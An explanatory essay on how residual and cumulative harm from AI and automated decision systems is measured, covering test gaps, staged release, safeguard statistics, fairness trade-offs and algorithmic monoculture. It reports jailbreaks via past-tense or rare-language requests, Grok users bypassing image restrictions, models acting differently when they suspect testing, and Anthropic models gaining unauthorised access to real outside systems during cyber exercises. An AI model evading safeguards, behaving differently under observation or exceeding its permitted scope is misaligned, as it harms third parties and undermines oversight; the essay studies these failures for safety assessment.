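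If the specification required the program to treat carers fairly, rejecting them would count as a failure and ordinary tests could catch it. A careful provider would add that requirement, but only after realising that the program might exclude carers. The provider would also have to identify any other groups the program might exclude while still meeting its specification. It would then have to persuade a customer who asked for people who stay to accept the new requirements.

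Misuse creates a different problem for testers, because the number of attempts can change while the program stays the same. Suppose 1% of applicants hide text in their CVs to raise their scores, and it works for a fifth of them. In 10,000 applications, that gives 20 undeserved high scores, each of which disadvantages an honest applicant. If somebody then posts the trick online and 30% of applicants try it with the same success rate, the number rises to 600. Srivastava notes that the rate of attempts changes with the system and its controls, so a test result holds only for the version and the amount of effort that the testers tried.

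One event can belong to more than one pathway, as when misuse succeeds because of a fault. Adding the losses from the three pathways would then count some harm twice, so the sum is an upper bound on the total. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that his method leads to better decisions. But separating the pathways is only a way of classifying losses, and it is valid whether or not the rest of the method is useful.

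### What tests leave out of real use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and in the world. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the more reliable models. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

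Testing before release misses harm partly because many benchmarks measure something narrower than their names suggest. They often use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut. A patient asking a model for advice doesn't provide a list of possible answers, and may be frightened, leave out an important symptom, or return the next day with his own theory about what is wrong.

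Most tests end after one answer or one task, but a person may consult the same chatbot for a year, so these tests can miss harms that depend on a history of use. A developer can simulate long conversations, but the simulated user doesn't lose a job or stop seeing friends along the way. Observing a year of real use would also take a year, which is longer than most developers wait between models.

People also use systems in ways and places that testers didn't try. Researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, and requests in languages that were rare in the training data have sometimes worked too. Once users find such a gap, they can share it. Developers therefore hire red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams improve on a fixed set of questions because they can change their approach as they go, but Bengio and colleagues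 report that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and which tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all, so a red team's failure to find problems doesn't show that the risk is low.

Some tests are too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and would have needed to build harder ones. It still thought the model was roughly in line with earlier progress, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. Models may also act differently when they suspect they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*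 (cheema, 2026) relays Anthropic's November 2026 finding that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a choice, in 43% of audited transcripts.

Testing can still be useful even when its results are inconclusive. In 2025, several developers sensibly added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also write that computer scientists can't yet give the kind of quantified assurance that older safety-critical industries have to provide. An AI developer that reports a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 can usually defend that figure for its own test set, but much less often for its customers' use of the model.

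### When the tests reached real systems

In 2026, some tests themselves caused harm. Anthropic reported in September that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure of these cases, also noted that OpenAI had reported its own models breaking out of a test environment nine days earlier.

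Anthropic first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

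Anthropic's usual checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a short test might have ended before anything went wrong. Anthropic has since added an exercise of this kind, and says other gaps probably remain.

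Such events can also be rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a two in three chance of seeing none. But these runs weren't random. One outside company had built all the exercises, and four of the six runs attacked the same target. A developer could have run a huge number of other tests without getting closer to finding the problem. The search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August.

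A separate test at the UK AI Security Institute produced a much higher rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. Finding behaviour this common required the right test conditions rather than thousands of trials, and it would have been better to create those conditions on an isolated network.

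### Risk and uncertainty

All the calculations above assume that someone can estimate the odds. Economists often use "risk" only when this is possible, and "uncertainty" when it isn't. The chance that a program misreads a foreign diploma is a risk in this sense, because a provider can collect diplomas and count the mistakes. The effect of ten years of automated hiring on the careers people choose is uncertain, because the provider has no sample from which to estimate a likelihood and so can't combine likelihood with severity.

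Van Lier and colleagues similarly say that evidence-based design can deal with "uncertainties" but not with "unknowns", such as what a robot will learn after release or how people will change their habits around it. Nobody can simulate a whole society in a laboratory, so the full effects appear only once the technology is in use. Imagining scenarios is of limited help, because nobody knows how probable each one is.

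Developers' own ratings don't always distinguish a risk that has been measured as small from one that is poorly understood. After the test incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. That was a reasonable response, but a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which kind of risk it describes.

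*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, uses this distinction to argue that risk management is a poor fit for generative AI. Howell accepts that it probably suits older software, which follows explicit rules, but generative AI produces endlessly varied output and interacts with human systems that nobody fully understands. Rules based on risk management can't prevent harm from outcomes that nobody could have foreseen, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would rather have rules for specific uses, with redress and insurance for people who get hurt.

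It is hard to deny that someone has to be the first to experience a problem that only real use can reveal. But much of the harm in this section could have been identified before release. A provider could have included foreign diplomas in its tests, or asked what happens to carers. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and a misconfigured network is a familiar kind of accident. If "uncertainty" includes everything a developer didn't check, Howell's argument can be used to excuse harm that the developer could have foreseen.

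Organizations can also prepare for harms they can't predict. Kolt, a legal scholar, agrees that nobody can reliably forecast "unknown unknowns", but criticizes conventional risk analysis for encouraging officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. He concludes that regulators should try several unrelated approaches at once, keep experimenting and give more weight to the worst outcomes. Srivastava similarly asks for a "stressed loss", the damage in a severe but plausible scenario, without estimating how likely that scenario is. The chain of shops could ask what it would do if the program had ranked every application in reverse order for a month. It could then check whether it had kept the old applications, even without knowing the odds of such a failure.

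### Who pays for the learning

The best reply to Howell is that a developer can let a few people use a product before releasing it to everyone. Society still learns from harm this way, but much less harm occurs.

Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1 use out of 10,000. By the 3/*n* bound, the developer needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those uses will produce three failures on average. A fault ten times rarer requires 300,000 uses, again with about three failures on average. If the product goes straight to a million uses a day, the 1-in-10,000 fault causes 100 failures a day. If the developer takes two weeks to notice and repair it, it causes 1,400 failures instead of three.

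A trial period works only if people notice the harm quickly and the early users resemble the later ones. A wrongly rejected applicant normally gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so the provider might learn nothing from the first 30,000 applications. Most trial periods will end before a harm that takes a year to build up has done so, and some effects appear only when nearly everybody uses the same product.

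Developers often choose early users they trust rather than typical ones. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a precaution, and thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Mythos* calls that concern reasonable at the time, although the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. In June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company gave the next version to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and released the same model to the public with stricter safeguards. By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that enterprise customers could also use it through a code-scanning product without applying.

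Limiting early access to trusted users makes misuse less likely during that stage, but developers learn less about what the public will do. A bank's security team won't ask a model the questions that a lonely teenager asks. Srivastava also would not accept a small audience as a sufficient safeguard against severe or irreversible harm, because limiting exposure reduces how many people the harm can reach but doesn't block it. If the evidence on such a harm is unresolved, his rules require a separate control that is proven to stop the harm from reaching people.

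Staged release also limits only who uses a product, and people who don't use it can still be harmed. If a chain tries the hiring program in three shops, all the harm from the trial falls on the people who apply there. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered weren't taking part in any trial, and one of the models was an internal research model, so limiting the number of customers would not have protected those organisations.

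So staged release can greatly reduce the harm from learning, but some people still bear it, often without having agreed to. Howell's case for redress is strongest for these people. The provider of the hiring program could promise to compensate anyone the program wrongly rejects during the trial, though the provider would have to check the rejected applications to identify them.

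## What safeguards leave behind

A provider that finds a fault before release usually adds a safeguard and reports how well it works as a percentage. Even an accurate percentage can be a poor measure of how much harm remains, because use of the product may grow, people may reach the same model by another route, or the model may become more capable. Some safeguards can only move errors from one group of people to another.

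### A smaller share of a growing number

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had just updated the model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that, after the update, responses on suicide and self-harm fell short of its own guidelines 65% less often.

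A 65% cut leaves 35%. If *N* is the number of such conversations before the update, the number of poor responses returns to its old level once there are

$$\frac{N}{0.35} \approx 2.9N$$

conversations. If use doubles every year, that takes about 18 months. (This assumes that people in crisis remain the same share of users and talk to the chatbot as much as before.) By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If the share is still 0.15%, that makes 1.5 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

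OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.5 million users would not show how many people are harmed each week. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A poor response may also cause no injury. It might, for example, be a kind reply that leaves out a helpline number. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Many of these users presumably had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death is a question for the courts. Outsiders can't even calculate the number of poor responses in ordinary traffic,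 because OpenAI published how much their rate fell but not the original rate.

Newer tests show further improvement. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published tests of 77 model versions from eight developers. It simulated 157 users, many designed as difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations, which automated judges scored for 14 kinds of behaviour. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The older models may have done better in their original apps, which Transluce could no longer test.

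Many of the remaining problems arise when a request looks like an ordinary task. The models still help write a story about suicide when the details suggest that the user is writing about himself, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. Developers usually fix the obvious cases first, so a second 65% cut will probably be harder than the first.

Results for teenagers are less encouraging. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than one in four cases where it should have. OpenAI disputes the findings and says its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not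 safe for kids*). Both may be right. The increase could occur because ChatGPT displays the information more readily or because more teenagers are in distress, and in either case it doesn't measure how many teenagers should have seen the information and didn't.

An automatic safeguard runs in every conversation, but a team of people can read only a limited number. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. If a team can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day, it can read all of them when 1,000 are flagged. If use of the product then grows 2.9 times and flagged conversations grow with it, the team will read only about a third of them, even though the safeguard itself has not changed.

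Other safeguards work only for people who switch them on. In 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact someone the user trusts if the user is in crisis. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that a person in crisis could find it difficult to set up.

### One model, several ways in

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through its public account on the social network X or through its own website and app. In late December 2025, X users began asking the public account to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. In mid-January, X announced new restrictions, including a block on such images in public posts.

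The public account stopped posting the images in large numbers, but people could still get them elsewhere. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found users bypassing the restrictions through Grok's website and its image and video tool, Grok Imagine.

Nine journalists then tested the chatbot more systematically for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published in February 2026. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok produced sexualised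 images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had written that they would use the images to degrade the person.

On 27 and 28 January the reporters sent another 43 prompts and got sexualised images for 29, or 67%. Reuters couldn't establish whether the company had changed anything. If it had changed nothing, and the prompts were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the lower rate is only weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical prompts, which suggests that the problem had a technical solution.

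On 20 January, a Euronews journalist asked Grok for a sexual image and received a refusal stating that xAI had blocked such content. That single check could easily have given the wrong impression that the safeguard worked.

The effect of such a gap also depends on what blocked users do next. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 abusive requests for images a day, 800 through its public account and 200 through its website, and fulfils them all. The company then adds a filter that blocks 95% of the requests to the public account. The chatbot now produces 240 abusive images a day, 40 through the account and 200 through the website, a reduction of 76%. If half of the 760 blocked requests are made again on the website, the total rises to 620, a reduction of only 38%, but a company that measured only the public account would still report 95%.

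A dispute over chatbots' election answers also involved access to the same model through different interfaces. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR the day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) covers a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was about a third for Anthropic's Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's answers. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said results on the ordinary website were comparable.

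Even if the website had done much better, Anthropic's explanation would cover only the website's users, not voters who use products that other companies build on the developer interface. Transluce, which had special access to compare the consumer apps with the developer interface on mental health, found that the apps weren't generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. Timing matters more with elections than with most other subjects, because a later correction doesn't help a voter who has already missed a registration deadline.

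### When the model improves faster than the safeguard

Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Kimi models, so anyone can run a copy. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises in a later stage, when the model learned by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

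Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

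The new training added 57.2 percentage points, and the safeguard removed 9.5, about a sixth of the increase. The residual risk is lower than the new model's inherent risk, but on this measure it is more than twice as high as the old model's risk. A risk assessment that compared K3.1 Pro only with its unrestricted version would show an improvement, even though that version was never available to download.

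Going from 90.5% to 81% reduces the chance of success by about a tenth, so under the misuse formula in the previous section, 12% more attempts would cancel the benefit. This suggests how small the reduction is, though the percentages don't apply directly to actual break-ins because real attackers don't usually get a hint.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what is already available. It didn't want its free model to push the limits of what attackers can do, and it ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its count, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that the capability should spread gradually.

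That argument is fair for a single release, since a criminal who can already get a model that scores 85.7% gains little from one that scores 81%. But if every developer measures itself against its competitors' latest models, each release can look harmless while the ability available to everyone keeps growing. Being "behind the closed models" can also mean being only months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute calls the growing ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The provider of a closed model can cut off an abusive customer or add another filter after release, but Moonshot can't recall a file that people have downloaded. Anyone with enough computing power could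 also retrain the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

### Errors that a safeguard can only move

In these cases, a better safeguard would have left less harm without making anybody worse off. But fairness measures can conflict mathematically, so improving one can make another worse.

Suppose the hiring program flags applicants who seem likely to quit within a year, and the chain of shops rejects everyone it flags. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who really would quit. Three rates then describe how well the program works for that group:

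- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who really would quit.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of quitters the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who would have stayed but whom the program flags anyway.

In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* would quit, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Out of every 100 flags, 100 × PPV are correct and the rest are wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have stayed gives

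$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It holds for any program that sorts people into two classes. If two groups have different base rates, and the program has the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both, their false-positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly.

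In this invented example, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would quit | 500 | 200 |
| Quitters flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Would have stayed | 500 | 800 |
| Stayers wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of quitters in each. But someone who would have stayed is four times as likely to be rejected if they are in group A. The provider could lower group A's rate of wrongful rejection to 7.5% while keeping flags just as reliable, but the program could then catch only 17.5% of group A's quitters instead of 70%. The provider could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 180 people in group B, which would help nobody in group A.

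The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. The identity explains how both statements could be true.

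Critics mostly accept the algebra but dispute what it means. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that predictions can be fair to every individual and still produce unequal false-positive rates between groups, because those rates depend on who else is in each group. On this view, the gap between 30% and 7.5% isn't by itself evidence of unfairness. That may be right about the program, but the gap still matters to the chain, which decided what to do with the flags.

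Another objection is that the base rates may reflect how the chain treats its workers. If half of group A quit because the chain gave them the worst shifts, the program would be predicting the effects of the chain's own behaviour and penalising applicants for them. Giving group A better shifts would narrow the gap in quit rates. COMPAS had a similar problem, since its makers could observe new arrests but not new crimes, and police are more likely to catch some offenders than others.

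The identity also doesn't determine the total harm. If better data raised the PPV for group A to 0.85 at the same FNR, its false-positive rate would fall from 30% to about 12%, and 88 fewer people would lose a job they should have had. The chain could also interview flagged applicants instead of rejecting them, and a wrong flag would then take half an hour of someone's time. The provider would still have to choose which kinds of equality to give up.

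### When the safeguard does the harm

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that look for something rare. If 0.15% of a million chatbot users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. Even an impressive detector, one that identified 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who aren't, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the people not at risk. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

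The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the company responds to it. Showing a helpline number to a ChatGPT user who doesn't need it does little harm. A message to a teenager's parents is more serious, especially if the teenager was researching a school essay or the parents are part of the problem. A company may therefore wait for more evidence before it sends an alert, and then it will miss some people at risk. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alert despite explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

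OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, and that may well explain the result. But the institute warns that such features can give parents false confidence. A mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her child that night is in the same position as the testers, and she probably thinks that somebody is now watching. If she would otherwise have sat up with her child, the safeguard has made things worse.

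Blocking also denies useful help to people who mean no harm. Transluce calls creative writing about suicide a grey area, and a chatbot that declined all of it would turn away novelists and grieving relatives along with people in danger. Moonshot's removal of security material presumably makes its model less useful to volunteers who look for flaws to repair, as well as to attackers. The number of moderation decisions reversed on appeal gives a rough idea of how often social media platforms block content wrongly, but people refused by a chatbot often have nowhere to appeal.

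Changing a model to fix one problem can also affect its other behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after the October update. The share of acceptable answers to difficult requests for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89%. But on a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The changes in factual performance are small, and OpenAI doesn't establish whether the safety training caused them. Most people would accept them in return for better answers about suicide, but users who asked only factual questions got a slightly worse product.

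### Compared with no safeguard

A safeguard can prevent more harm than it leaves behind even while the remaining harm increases, so the arithmetic at the start of this section makes OpenAI's update look worse than it was. Suppose there were 100 poor responses per week before the update. Once use has grown to 2.9 times its earlier level, there are again about 100 per week, but without the update there would be about 286. The update therefore prevents about 186 per week, and that number also grows with use.

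The restrictions on Grok were incomplete, but they ended the mass production of sexualised images in public posts. That matters a great deal to the people in the photographs, because thousands of strangers may see a public post. Anyone who dismisses a safeguard because it doesn't stop every harm should explain why having none would be better. That comparison should include the safeguard's side effects, which can outweigh the benefit if a wrong decision loses someone their job and a right one saves the company a little money.

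A safeguard can easily look effective when it is compared only with having no safeguard. In Transluce's simulated conversations, some of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2% of the time, and others did so up to 36% of the time. If one developer can reach 2%, much of the harm that remains after another developer's safeguards is avoidable with existing methods. A model could also get a low score by refusing to discuss anything difficult, so a fair comparison between developers would need to count how often each model refuses people it could have helped.

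## How small and shared errors add up

A system that gets one decision in a thousand wrong would meet many acceptance criteria. But people deal with many systems over many years. Cumulative harm comes from many small effects, each of which may look acceptable alone. A provider that assesses one product at a time will usually see only its own contribution to that harm.

### One error in a thousand, a thousand times over

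Suppose every automated decision about a woman has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. She gets through one decision without an error with probability 0.999, and through a thousand with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Her chance of at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The formula for a clean run of tests also gives the chance that one person suffers no errors, with *n* now counting the decisions made about her. At three decisions a day, she would reach a thousand in eleven months. Out of 100 people with that many decisions, about 37 would suffer no error, 37 would suffer one and 26 would suffer two or more.

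Many of these errors hardly matter, as when a spam filter hides a newsletter. How much the others matter depends on how the damage combines. Sometimes it simply adds up. If a wrongly blocked card payment takes half an hour on the phone to fix, four take two hours, and an assessor can find the total by multiplying.

Other harm rises sharply once errors pass a threshold. Suppose a family can get through two wrongly stopped benefit payments in a year, but a third makes it miss the rent and lose its home. If these errors occur at random and average one per family per year, about 8% of families suffer three or more. If they average two, 32% do. Doubling the errors therefore quadruples the evictions, so an agency that found one error a year tolerable can't assume that a second program with the same error rate will only double the harm.

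Errors can also feed the next decision. A hiring program wrongly rejects someone, she spends three more months out of work, and the next program marks her down for the gap. If each error causes *r* further errors on average, and *r* is below 1, a single original error leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total is two errors when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and errors continue until something outside the loop stops them. A provider that tests its program on fresh applications measures only the original error.

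Severity scores don't capture this build-up well. *HALF* considers cumulative disadvantage, but it gives a weight of 2 out of 3 to the fields where it expects such disadvantage (education, recommendations and translation), because the effects there are usually less immediate and easier to reverse. That weight is sensible for one biased recommendation, but it doesn't reflect how many a pupil receives.

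### Starting with the river instead of the factory

Environmental regulators met this problem decades ago. Suppose each factory on a river releases 15% of the pollution that the fish can survive. Six factories together release 90%, and a seventh takes the total to 105%, although its permit application may be identical to the other six. An assessor who reads only that application can't tell whether the fish will survive. She has to assess the whole river, including who else uses it and who plans to build there next.

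US regulations issued in 1978 made it a legal duty to assess cumulative impacts. They defined a cumulative impact as a project's effect added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Under the regulations, such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". EU law likewise requires developers of large projects to describe how their projects' effects add to those of existing and approved projects.

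The United States has since retreated. The White House council that wrote the 1978 regulations withdrew them in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also held, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that the agency approving a railway didn't have to study the separate oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. Critics complain that cumulative studies take years, involve a lot of guesswork and hold one developer responsible for what others do. The owner of the seventh factory has a fair grievance, though a regulator could make all seven cut their pollution a little instead of refusing the last one.

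AI assessments tend to start with a single project. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal to the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) ask a project team to summarize its project, consult the people it may affect, and revisit the assessment as the system and its surroundings change. This is thorough, but a project team rarely has its competitors' records, so it may miss errors that add up across their systems.

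A cumulative assessment for AI would start with a group of people, such as everyone who applies for shop work in one city. The assessor would list the programs used to screen them, how often each is used, and which share a model. She would express the errors in one unit, such as months out of work, include the programs that employers plan to buy, and look for the point where the harm rises sharply. Somebody would then need the power to make several companies reduce their errors at once. No provider can do all this alone, so it is a job for a regulator with a legal right to the figures.

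### Whether the errors hit the same people

The list of programs that share a model matters because their errors are often not independent. When programs rely on the same or similar models, the same error can occur in many places at once, which is called correlated failure.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and every applicant applies to all ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same applicant the same verdict, the chance is 20%. In both cases, a good applicant gets two wrongful rejections on average, and each employer would measure the same 20% error rate.

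Partial overlap can do much of the damage. Correlation runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, and a correlation of 0.1 between any two employers can arise in different ways. The ten programs might give one shared verdict on a tenth of the applicants and judge the rest separately. Or they might never share a verdict, but some applicants might have a higher chance of rejection everywhere. (The table assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard smooth curve.)

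| How the ten employers' errors overlap | Wrongful rejections per good applicant | Good applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0.1 |
| Correlation 0.1, chances vary smoothly | 2 | 170 |
| Correlation 0.1, shared verdict on a tenth | 2 | 20,000 |
| One model | 2 | 200,000 |

The two middle rows differ by a factor of more than 100, although the correlation between any two employers is the same in both. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together, so those joint failures have to be counted directly.

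### Studies of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture, borrowed from single-crop farming, for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan published the best-known model of it in 2021. In their idealised market, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that both share. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain a theorem about this market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*: in some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own. This can happen because separate algorithms bring separate information, which the firms lose when they switch to the shared one.

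In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. In 2023, Toups and colleagues examined commercial text, image and speech systems and found people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

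The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them using applicants' performance in online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, its programs rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was about 42%, and ten independent decisions at that rate would reject roughly 1 person in 6,000 from all ten. The observed share was also well above the paper's own baseline, which uses the rejection rate for each position.

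These rejections may not be errors, however. Someone who suits none of the ten jobs should expect ten rejections, and the study didn't test whether the games predict good work. The researchers compare their result with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, joint rejections were only as common as they would be if the firms decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists deliberately made their invented applicants about equally appealing, so the sample contained few people whom every firm had good reason to turn down.

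Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. But people don't apply for every job, and with a more realistic choice of positions, applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

An overall result can also hide harm in its parts. Across all positions, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate for white applicants, and American regulators treat a figure below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. But 10.6% of individual positions showed a significant gap and fell below 80%, and those positions received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. A cumulative assessment would therefore have to report the separate results as well as the total.

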